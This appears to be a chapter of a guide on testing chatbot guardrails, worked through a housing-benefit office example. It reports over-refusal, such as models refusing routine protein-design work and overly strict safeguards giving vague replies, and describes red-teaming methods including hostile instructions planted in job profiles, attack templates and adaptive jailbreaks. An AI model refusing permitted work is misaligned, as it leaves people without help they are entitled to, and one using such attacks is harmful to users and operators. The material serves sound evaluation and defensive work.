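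The rule needs a real probability, and a filter's score usually isn't one. Suppose a supplier tests its filter on equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages, and 90% of those that score 0.9 are hostile, which gives odds of 9 to 1. At the housing-benefit office, harmless conversations outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. If 80% of the messages that score 0.8 were hostile in the supplier's test, the same correction gives 4 to 99, or 3.9%. If every hostile message led to harm, the office should block messages that score 0.9 and let through those that score 0.8.

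### When hostile messages are rare

Suppose the office's filter catches 95% of the 1,000 hostile conversations each month and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000. It flags 950 hostile conversations and 1,980 innocent ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. Catching every hostile conversation would raise that share only to 34%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

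*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for 100,000 interactions, using a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. If only 0.1% are attacks, the figure falls to 8.3%. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of plausible attack rates. It also suggests saving some checks for high-value moments, such as large bank transfers, where attacks are a larger share of traffic.

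Tests of real detectors show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector ranked a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs were attacks and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless run mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. About 12% of alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 4% were when all of them were difficult cases. The office has difficult cases too, such as a claimant who asks what counts as fraud because she is afraid she has committed it.

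Simple pattern checks have a similar weakness. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), every legitimate message that the filter blocked contained a harmless number in the same format as a sensitive one. The filter flagged a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers. The test used deliberately awkward examples, so its error rates don't apply to normal traffic, but the same errors could occur in benefit letters, which contain many reference numbers. The office should list its own formats in the scope and check that the filter lets them through.

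So far the calculation has treated every hostile message as a harm, but the chatbot will handle many of them safely without a filter. If it responds safely to 95% of hostile messages, only about 47.5 of the 950 in the flagged group would lead to a bad reply. If a bad reply does 20 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate message, blocking the whole group would prevent harm equal to 950 such refusals but cause 1,980 of them. The filter would be worth using only if a bad reply did at least 42 times as much harm as a refusal. A team that buys a filter without first testing how the application performs without one can easily overestimate the benefit.

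### What should follow a flag

Blocking would also produce 1,980 false refusals, almost ten times the office's own limit of 200. The office could pass flagged conversations to a person. Suppose a member of staff can check one at a cost of r and always judges it correctly. Review is better than letting the message through when r < pm, and better than blocking when r < (1 − p)c. It is therefore the best choice when p lies between r/m and 1 − r/c. If c is 1, m is 20 and r is 0.2, the range is 1% to 80%. The office's average flag falls within it whether the office counts every hostile message as a harm (32%) or only those that would get a bad reply (1.6%).

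The formula leaves out some practical limits on review. Reviewing 2,930 flags a month at three minutes each would take about 147 hours, roughly one full-time job. Claimants who write at night would have to wait until morning. A reviewer who sees two false alarms for every real one may also start to approve everything.

Most flags can be handled more simply. Google suggests giving a pre-scripted reply, or running the prompt again in case the model gives a safe answer the second time. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that separates detection from response. Several small detectors run at once, each for one thing, such as personal data or signs of self-harm. A "policy manager" then selects an action, such as masking the text or giving a warning, according to the risk and the customer's rules. A bank and a hospital can therefore use the same detector and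 respond differently.

The office might choose these responses.

| What the filter finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A card number in a question | Mask the number and answer the question | The user made an innocent mistake |
| A question on someone else's behalf | Answer, with a warning to check certain facts | The user means well but may not know everything |
| Signs of acute distress | Give an emergency number at once and offer a member of staff | A refusal could be dangerous |
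| An attempt to provoke an insult | Block and send a scripted reply | A refusal costs little |
| A deadline in a draft answer that isn't on the official page | Block the draft and show the page | A wrong date could cost someone their home |

A safeguard can also offer a weaker service instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a filter flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, but they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false flag does less harm under this approach, so c falls and the blocking rule justifies a more cautious setting. The housing-benefit office could similarly show the relevant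 official page instead of a written answer.

### Filters that read a written policy

Most filters come with fixed categories, such as violence or hate speech. The office also needs to catch things that no general list includes, such as telling a landlord about a tenant's claim. It could train its own classifier, but that would require thousands of labelled examples and retraining whenever the rules changed.

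Some newer guardrails read the team's rules each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models of this kind, which anyone can download. The team supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model decides whether the text breaks the policy and explains why. The team can change the filter by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach where harms are changing, the subject is nuanced or the team has few examples, and where accuracy and an explanation matter more than speed.

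OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the models are slow and expensive to run on everything. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has a reasoning model examine it. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts when it had to apply several policies at once. GPT-5, a much larger general model, did so for 43.2% in its reasoning mode. The written reasoning can include things that are not in the policy, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model flagged something.

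Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in much more detail in *SafePyramid*. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations in ten fields, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice, with three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level rewrites the policy with invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model under test has to list exactly which rules each conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table gives the percentage of completely correct lists.

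| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model almost never handled a whole policy with exceptions correctly, but it did so 42.3% of the time when it judged one rule at a time and received each rule with the parts of the policy that affected it. A team can do the same by writing each exception next to the rule it changes. Common mistakes included treating a quotation or a denial as if the chatbot had endorsed the statement, and applying an exception because of one phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

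These guardrails would do better in many applications than their scores suggest. A filter often only needs to notice that a conversation breaks some rule, but a model that finds five out of six violations gets no credit here for identifying the complete list. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which came from a majority vote of three language models. Experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. The low scores on exceptions are still a good reason to keep a policy short.

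Checking one rule at a time would take the office 2.9 million checks a month, because each conversation would have to be checked against 29 rules. If a fast filter ran first and only the 2,930 conversations it flagged were checked, the total would fall to about 85,000. If the second check then cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, 198 innocent conversations and about 900 hostile ones would remain. The office could block them all and stay just within its limit of 200 false refusals. It can't infer from OpenAI's or SafePyramid's results whether the second check would be that accurate on questions about housing benefit, so it would have to measure this itself.

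### False refusals in current models

An application can also refuse legitimate requests because of the model or service it runs on. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design, a routine part of drug research. Its 141 prompts come in sets of three, each requesting the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or other target under tighter control. The models received identical prompts and a neutral instruction to act as a research assistant, yet their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

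A low refusal rate wasn't necessarily a good sign, because three models answered even the prompts that Weidener and colleagues thought every model should refuse. The researchers therefore measured how well each model separated the harmless prompts from the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 did this best, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts. This measure counts refusing those prompts as correct, which a scientist working on an antidote to a toxin might dispute.

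Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues concluded that the refusals probably came from the service through which they reached the models, not from each model's judgement of the request. A team should therefore test a model through the same service its users will use. Suppliers also change their filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company consulted experts, revised the written rules behind its biology filter and retrained the filter, which then flagged many fewer harmless requests. The office should repeat its refusal tests after a change like this, even if its product has not changed.

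Overly strict guardrails can also make an application less useful even when it doesn't refuse outright. In Singapore in 2026, the testing company AIDX examined a feature of SEEK's job site JobStreet that compares a candidate's profile with a job advertisement and offers advice on applying. AIDX put hostile instructions into the profiles of invented candidates. It found that when safety controls were too restrictive, the system avoided harmful output but tended to give neutral or passive replies that were less helpful. The testers observed this effect but didn't measure it. The office's plan would miss the same problem, because a claimant who asks about eviction and gets a vague paragraph about contacting the council hasn't technically been refused and so won't count towards the limit of 200.

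AIDX also warned that a crash or timeout can stop a hostile prompt by accident. If the user sees only an error message, neither the user nor the team can tell whether a safeguard worked or the software broke. The office should record the reason for each refusal and explain it to the user in plain words.

### More access for verified users

When the same request can be useful from one person and dangerous from another, no single safeguard setting suits every user. Security work is the clearest case, because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Developers have responded with tiered access, which lets verified users do more than the general public can.

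OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 and expanded it in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do more specialised security work. OpenAI reports completion rates on its own set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login.

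| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused. The requests were unusually risky, so Blue may help more with everyday defensive work. Even so, a team that wants fewer false refusals should find out which layer is causing them before it loosens any layer.

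Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. A small average gap can still include a large loss for the few researchers whose work the safeguards cover.

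Most application teams can't pass these privileges on to their customers. OpenAI limits trusted access to approved internal work and forbids using it in products for customers. A company that sells a security chatbot would therefore have to build it on the standard model, even if its own security staff had been approved for trusted access.

A team can still create tiers inside its own application. Suppose a question about how people forge tenancy agreements scores 0.9 on the housing-benefit office's filter. That score meant an 8.3% chance that the message was hostile when it came from a member of the public. If the office's fraud investigators sign in, and only one in 10,000 of their messages is hostile, the same score means a chance of about 0.09%. That is below the filter's setting of 4.8%, so the filter should let the investigators' question through.

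The calculation changes if the investigators' version can also open claimants' records. A miss might then be 2,000 times as bad as a refusal, which lowers the setting to 0.05%, and the office should block the question or have someone review it. A thief who stole an investigator's password would also benefit from the investigators' good record. OpenAI has faced the same problem, and since September 2026 it has required individual members of its programme to sign in with a physical security key. The office could let investigators ask about forgery with an ordinary sign-in and require a key only when they open a record.

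## From the scope to the tests

The housing-benefit office chose its safeguards partly on the untested assumptions that its filter would catch 95% of hostile conversations and that the chatbot would copy deadlines from the official page unchanged. It has to measure both before launch, and it can use its scope to decide what to test, how intensively and how often.

### From profiles to prompts

The office can build test prompts by combining its user profiles with the topics people ask about. Five kinds of user, six kinds of deadline and ten wordings of each combination would give the 300 questions the office has already set a pass mark for. The wordings should vary as real messages do. A claimant who reads little English may misspell "eviction", a support worker may leave out a fact about the client, and someone in distress may mention a court date only in the last line. Each prompt also needs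 a note on what a safe answer must contain for that user, since Kempermann and colleagues found that an answer that suits one person could endanger another.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the stakes are higher. Test sets of this size are enough to find common faults but far too small to rule out rare ones.

The scope also determines what to measure. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, the testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured how many of the requests it refused were ones it should have answered. The testers of a recruitment tool compared its results by sex and race. Testers used standard benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check whether an application answered correctly from its owner's documents. In most cases they used test data specific to the application.

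### GovTech's pilot

The pilot that Goh and colleagues published in July 2025 shows the whole process on a small scale. They began by listing risks for government chatbots in three categories. Undesirable content covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Specialised advice covers law, money and medicine, where people may trust an unqualified answer because it comes from the government. Political content could make the public service look biased. Goh and colleagues also divided some risks by severity, so that an agency could warn users who make discriminatory remarks but ban those who use hate speech.

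GovTech kept the three kinds of advice separate so that a team could drop tests that make no sense for its product, such as the medical tests in the case of the biology chatbot. The housing-benefit office would have more trouble with the legal tests. In one of GovTech's sample prompts, someone who has just received a legal demand asks what to do. A claimant with an eviction notice asks much the same thing, and the office wants the chatbot to help. The office would have to rewrite these tests so that the chatbot passes if it explains the rules and fails if it predicts the outcome of a court case.

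Each GovTech prompt targets one risk, so a failure is easy to interpret. Some prompts use Singlish, Singapore's form of English, because a model trained mainly on Western text may miss an insult in it. Goh and colleagues made the 33,600 harder prompts by putting the 1,600 basic ones into known attack templates, producing an average of 21 versions of each. A team can compare the two sets to see how much an application's safety declines as the attacks become more complex.

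They judged only the replies of the two public-facing chatbots (black-box testing), so they could use the same tests on both even though the products were built differently. But a bad reply doesn't show which part of the application failed. IMDA therefore recommends then testing the parts, for example by switching them off one at a time. It also recommends checking the parts when the replies look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

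Goh and colleagues used refusals as a stand-in for safety, because deciding whether a response is safe is much harder than deciding whether a chatbot declined. To detect refusals, a team can search for phrases such as "I cannot", use a classifier trained to recognise them, or have a language model judge the response. The two chatbots responded in noticeably different ways, and a language model judge worked best for both.

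Counting refusals works well for testing requests for political opinions, which a government chatbot should never give, but badly for messages from people in danger. One of GovTech's self-harm examples reads like a message from someone about to take their own life. If the chatbot replied only that it couldn't help, the test would count that as a success. The housing-benefit office should instead check for the reply it has already chosen for such messages, which gives an emergency number and offers contact with a member of staff.

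Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to fix them, and that people who had worried about the launch became more confident. They published no scores, so readers can't tell how much the chatbots improved. Their three cautions apply to any such score: a perfect one doesn't mean zero risk, a poor one doesn't prove that an application is unfit for release, and neither measures usefulness.

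### How many clean passes are enough

A team can calculate how much a perfect score is worth. Suppose the chatbot fails a share p of hostile prompts. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

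p ≈ 3/n.

When n tests produce no failures, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If the office's chatbot passed all 1,600 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile attempts a month would produce about two failures. To work out how many prompts to test, the office can divide 3 by the failure rate it would accept.

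| Limit | Failure rate | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad replies a month in 1,000 hostile attempts | 1% | About 300 |
| 1 a month | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 a year | About 0.008% | About 36,000 |
| 1 late deadline a month in 5,000 conversations | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The last row shows that the 300 questions the office plans to ask about deadlines are too few. Even if none of the answers gives a late deadline, the test shows only that the rate is below 1%, which could still mean nearly 50 late deadlines a month when the office's limit is one. A housing officer can't reasonably mark the 15,000 answers needed to test that limit. But the chatbot is supposed to copy dates word for word, so a simple program could compare each date with the official page, and the office could run thousands of questions overnight.

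These figures assume no failures. With one failure, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the office would need about 4,700 tests to show a rate below 0.1%. It would also need more tests to be confident about several limits at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which uses the same calculation for software that reads financial documents, suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the limits. With four limits, each gets 1.25%, and the office would need about 4,400 clean passes instead of 3,000.

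Such numbers are easy to get wrong. IMDA's Starter Kit states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but the correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a team would have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Kaur uses the arithmetic both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A few hundred clean passes are good evidence that a failure isn't common, but no practical benchmark is large enough for very rare failures. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as the ceiling. If a harm occurs fewer than about 1.4 times in 100,000 attempts, even 100,000 clean passes wouldn't double the odds that the true rate is half as high.

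A team may be able to learn more from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, including prompts that haven't yet produced one. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts, and extrapolate the trend to sets of prompts up to a thousand times as large. A team that can see only a chatbot's replies would have to run each prompt many times to estimate its probability, so the method is easier for the model's developer than for the housing-benefit office.

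### When the rule fails

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the test prompts resemble what people will send, but both assumptions often fail.

GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts are not independent tests. A chatbot that resists one prompt made from an attack template will probably resist most of the others made from it. Resisting all 33,600 would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than resisting 33,600 unrelated prompts, and a new template could still succeed every time.

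Running the same prompts again doesn't solve this. A team that runs 100 prompts 30 times has 3,000 results, but it has tested only 100 things a user might type. Repeat runs are useful because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers did so for 95%, so the paper recommends at least three runs. For a hard limit, though, the office should fail any prompt that produces even one dangerous answer, because a majority standard would count a prompt as safe if three of its 20 answers were dangerous.

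The rule of three also doesn't hold for prompts used to fix failures. A hard limit requires the office to correct failures and test again until none remain, so by the final clean result the developers have already seen the prompts. To apply the rule, the office needs new prompts that nobody used while making the fixes.

The test prompts may also be easier or harder than real attempts. If the office writes most of them in English and many of its hostile users write in Polish, the test won't represent the attempts it actually faces. If its prompts are cleverer than anything a bored user would try, it will overestimate the number of failures. It can partly correct for this by sorting a month's hostile messages from a trial into types, and giving each type the same share of the test as it had of those messages. This won't help with a fraudster who adapts each message to the last reply, so the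 office also needs a red team to test for that kind of attack.

### Matching the red team to the attacker

The office can turn each threat profile into a task for the red team. Suppose it keeps the email feature but sends copies only to the address on a claimant's record. The team's task would be to make the chatbot send a message anywhere else. For the skilled group that wants claimants' records, the office could invent a claimant and ask the team to find her address. Both tasks have a clear measure of success, which NIST recommends, and neither puts a real person's data at risk. If a team has to use a safe substitute for the real harm, NIST advises making the substitute at least as easy to achieve, so that failing at it is evidence that the team would also fail to cause the real harm.

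NIST wants the developer to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. The red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. Its members should be independent of the developer and have no reason to want the red team to fail. If the red team is weaker than the attacker, the developer can give it more resources or make its task easier.

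| | Attacker in the profile | Office's red team | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | Two weeks | Split the attack into stages and let testers start at each one |
| Skill | Specialists in attacking chatbots | General software testers | Hire a specialist, or switch off the input filter for some tests |
| Knowledge | May learn how the filters work | Knows only what users see | Share the design documents and the system prompt |
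| Persistence | Opens new accounts after a ban | Stops when banned | Let testers continue, and measure the effect of bans separately |

If some gap remains, NIST recommends a margin of safety, larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Suppose the office will release the chatbot only if a break-in takes at least 40 hours, and its testers succeed after 50. If the office thinks real attackers work twice as fast as its testers, they would need only 25 hours, so it should strengthen the safeguards.

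A red team's failure to break into a system is good evidence that the system is well protected only if the team would have broken into a badly protected one. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a team breaks into nine out of ten badly protected chatbots and one out of ten well protected ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a well protected chatbot as against a badly protected one. A team that breaks into nine out of ten of both kinds has an impressive success rate, but its failures provide no evidence either way. The office could check its own red team by secretly including a version of the chatbot with weakened safeguards. If the testers can't break into that version, their failure against the real one is weak evidence that it is well protected.

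Who should do the testing also depends on the profile. IMDA suggests technical specialists for hostile attacks, but subject experts or ordinary users for other harms. Debt advisers would be better than hackers at showing how a rushed support worker might end up with the wrong deadline. When a test needs many attempts, a team can use another language model to write an attack, read the reply and try again. The testing company Prism Eval did this with Changi Airport's chatbot, covering six kinds of harm. An automated attacker also imitates fairly well a casual user who has downloaded the same sort of tool.

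### Checking the evaluator

In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 14 of the 17 use cases relied on language models to judge the replies, and 13 used human reviewers, partly to check the automated scores. IMDA warns that language models can judge the same reply differently from one run to the next and may rate longer answers more highly.

To check a judge, the office should first have two people separately label the same replies using its written rules. If they often disagree, the rules are probably unclear, and no automated judge can apply them reliably. Once the labels are settled, the office can compare the judge's verdicts with them. Goh and colleagues point to a statistical method, the Alternative Annotator Test, for deciding whether a model's labels can replace human ones.

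Overall agreement is a poor measure because failures are rare. If 20 replies in 1,000 are unsafe, a judge that approves everything agrees with the humans 98% of the time. The office needs separate counts of the unsafe replies the judge catches and the safe ones it wrongly rejects. To get enough unsafe replies, the office can collect them from the version with weakened safeguards or have staff write some.

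Suppose the judge catches 80 out of 100 unsafe replies. Because it may have missed some failures, a clean result is consistent with a higher failure rate. The bound becomes 3/(0.8 × n), so 3,000 apparent passes would allow up to 1.25 failures a month, and the office would need 3,750 to reach its limit of one. If the judge also rejected 1% of safe replies, a chatbot with no faults would seem to fail about 37 of those 3,750 tests. Staff can check 37 replies in an afternoon but not the thousands the judge approved, so the office should prefer a judge that rejects too much to one that misses failures. IMDA made the same choice when it picked an evaluator for a public benchmark in its testing toolkit.

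### From attackers' effort to a decision

A red team's results don't show by themselves whether a product is safe enough to release. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, that might discourage nearly everyone or hardly anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to get from such results to a release decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The example follows UK AISI's five steps and concerns an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help beginners cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a preset amount of expected harm, T.

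Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the company records how many requests each of them completes and how many hours they take. They may tackle the requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. The company pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success but gives them no shares, since a shareholder might not want to delay the launch. When red-teamers get caught, the company adds hours to their totals instead of banning them, because a ban would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. It bases the added hours on a separate test of how long it takes to get round a ban.

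The company then puts these hours into a model of how far the safeguards deter misuse. The expected harm in a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of people who try, D is the damage each success would cause, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The company calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by using up attackers' time. If someone could complete r requests in r/Q hours without safeguards, where Q is the number of requests an hour, the same work now takes r/Q + E(r) hours. E(r) is the extra time that the red team measured.

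In an invented example, 100 people a year each have 100 hours to spend, and getting past the safeguards takes 60 of them.

| | Hours left for the attack | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 40 | 4% | 4 |

The protected assistant adds one success a year. If the company has set T at the damage from two successes a year, it can release the assistant. But suppose somebody later publishes a trick that cuts the 60 hours to 10. Attackers would have 90 hours left, and if their chance of success rose to 9%, the assistant would add six successes a year.

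For this reason the company keeps testing after release. Its red team searches the internet and black markets for new tricks, as an attacker would, and the company updates its estimate. If it expects the risk to exceed T, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a trick suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed a long time to finish their attacks, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

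Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do, and nobody can measure these directly. The model also assumes that the assistant affects the risk only through the time an attack takes. Cautious estimates help, but overly cautious ones will raise false alarms and lead a company to restrict a safe product. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several options. A company might instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, or it might help society withstand the harm.

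The housing-benefit office can compare effort with reward without calculating the integral. If its red team takes 40 hours to obtain one claimant's address, few fraudsters would bother. If the same method then works on 5,000 claimants, it is worth the effort. The office should therefore record how long the first and second successes each took. A thief could copy the records in an afternoon, so the office also needs a way to switch off the chatbot's access to them within minutes.

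### When to test again

IMDA recommends regularly rerunning a small part of the original tests, adding prompts when users' feedback reveals a gap, and repeating all the tests after a major change, such as a new model or system prompt. By the rule of three, if the office runs 100 prompts each month and all pass, the failure rate could still be 3%, or 30 failures a month. Such a check will catch a large drop in safety but not a gradual decline. After changing the model, the office should run all 3,000 prompts again.

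The office may also have to test more even if the software hasn't changed. If the chatbot becomes better known and hostile attempts rise from 1,000 a month to 5,000, a failure rate of 0.1% will produce five failures a month instead of one. To stay within the limit of one a month, the office would need to show a rate below 0.02%, which takes 15,000 tests without a failure.

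## The case for a common baseline, and whether general results carry over

So far the housing-benefit office has written its own risk list, limits and tests. Supporters of a common baseline think it should start from a shared list instead.

### Why start from a shared list

Some outputs are unacceptable in any product. A housing benefit office doesn't have to interview claimants to know that its chatbot must not sexualise children or explain how to make nerve gas, and the law already forbids some of this content. A shared list covers these harms from the start, so the office can use its interviews to find problems specific to housing benefit.

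Risks are also harder to drop from a list that somebody else wrote. Suppose a payday lender is scoping a chatbot that contacts customers about late payments. Its managers may prefer not to write down that some customers are suicidal, because they would then have to test for that risk and act on the results. If every lender uses a list that includes self-harm, a manager who wants to remove it has to explain why.

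Scoping works badly for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use for anything from homework to tax returns. The developer can't derive tests from a specific purpose, so a list of harms is the natural place to start.

The remaining arguments are about comparison and cost. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of more than 125 companies, universities and other organisations, makes them in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It complains that AI suppliers cite their own evaluations while each bank invents its own tests, so risk managers have little to compare. It argues that a neutral body could produce more credible evidence than a company testing its own product, and could spread the cost of expert test-writing across a whole industry. MLCommons runs such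 tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. Its main safety test has 24,000 prompts, while the housing-benefit office would need weeks to write 300 good ones.

For years, developers had no shared list of safety benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on the most advanced models. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running five existing benchmarks on 24 models. Banks still lack an official measure for generative AI. MLCommons points out in its letter that the US Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on the risks of financial models leaves out generative AI because the technology is new and changing fast.

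### How AILuminate works

MLCommons developed its own common baseline, AILuminate, with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, a test for general-purpose chatbots that covers 12 hazards in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The nonphysical hazards are other crimes, hate, defamation, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. MLCommons intends these ten as a minimum for every model in every region. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", and a team can switch them off if they don't matter for its product, so even the leading common baseline leaves a small part of its list to scoping.

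The 24,000 prompts form two equal sets, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret for official grading, because a developer who had seen the prompts could train a model to pass them. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. The other half imitate someone who knows a little about safety measures and might, for example, pretend to be a safety researcher. No prompts imitate an expert who adapts to each reply.

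The evaluator combines several language models to check whether each reply breaks the rules. MLCommons keeps its details secret too, because a developer could otherwise build a copy into its product as a filter, and the product would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it also flags many safe ones.

A system's score, S, is the percentage of its replies that the evaluator marks as unsafe. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

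S* = S / S_ref

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with under 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. This table gives the rules, the grades of the 15 systems in the first English results, and the boundaries on the scale of a newer draft test for jailbreaking.

| Grade | Rule | Systems with this grade, English v1.0 | Unsafe replies, draft jailbreak scale |
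|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0 | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 4 | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 8 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | S* between 1.5 and 3 | 2 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 1 | Above 46.3% |

As the last column shows, a system could give an unsafe reply to one prompt in five and still be graded "Good", because the grade is relative to a reference system that fails on about 15%. The evaluator's false alarms inflate these figures, but the housing-benefit office couldn't treat "Good" as a pass, because it allows failures on only 5% of hostile attempts.

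The English grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are for 2024 models, so they can't guide what a team should buy now. Version 1.0 is still the current safety test, with results in English and French and a Chinese version in draft. The newest results come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which applies known attack techniques to the ordinary prompts. Of 39 anonymous systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than in normal use, six of them by two grades, and none did better than Good. A determined attacker would probably do more damage. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues report, Prism Eval adapted its prompts to the system it was attacking, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

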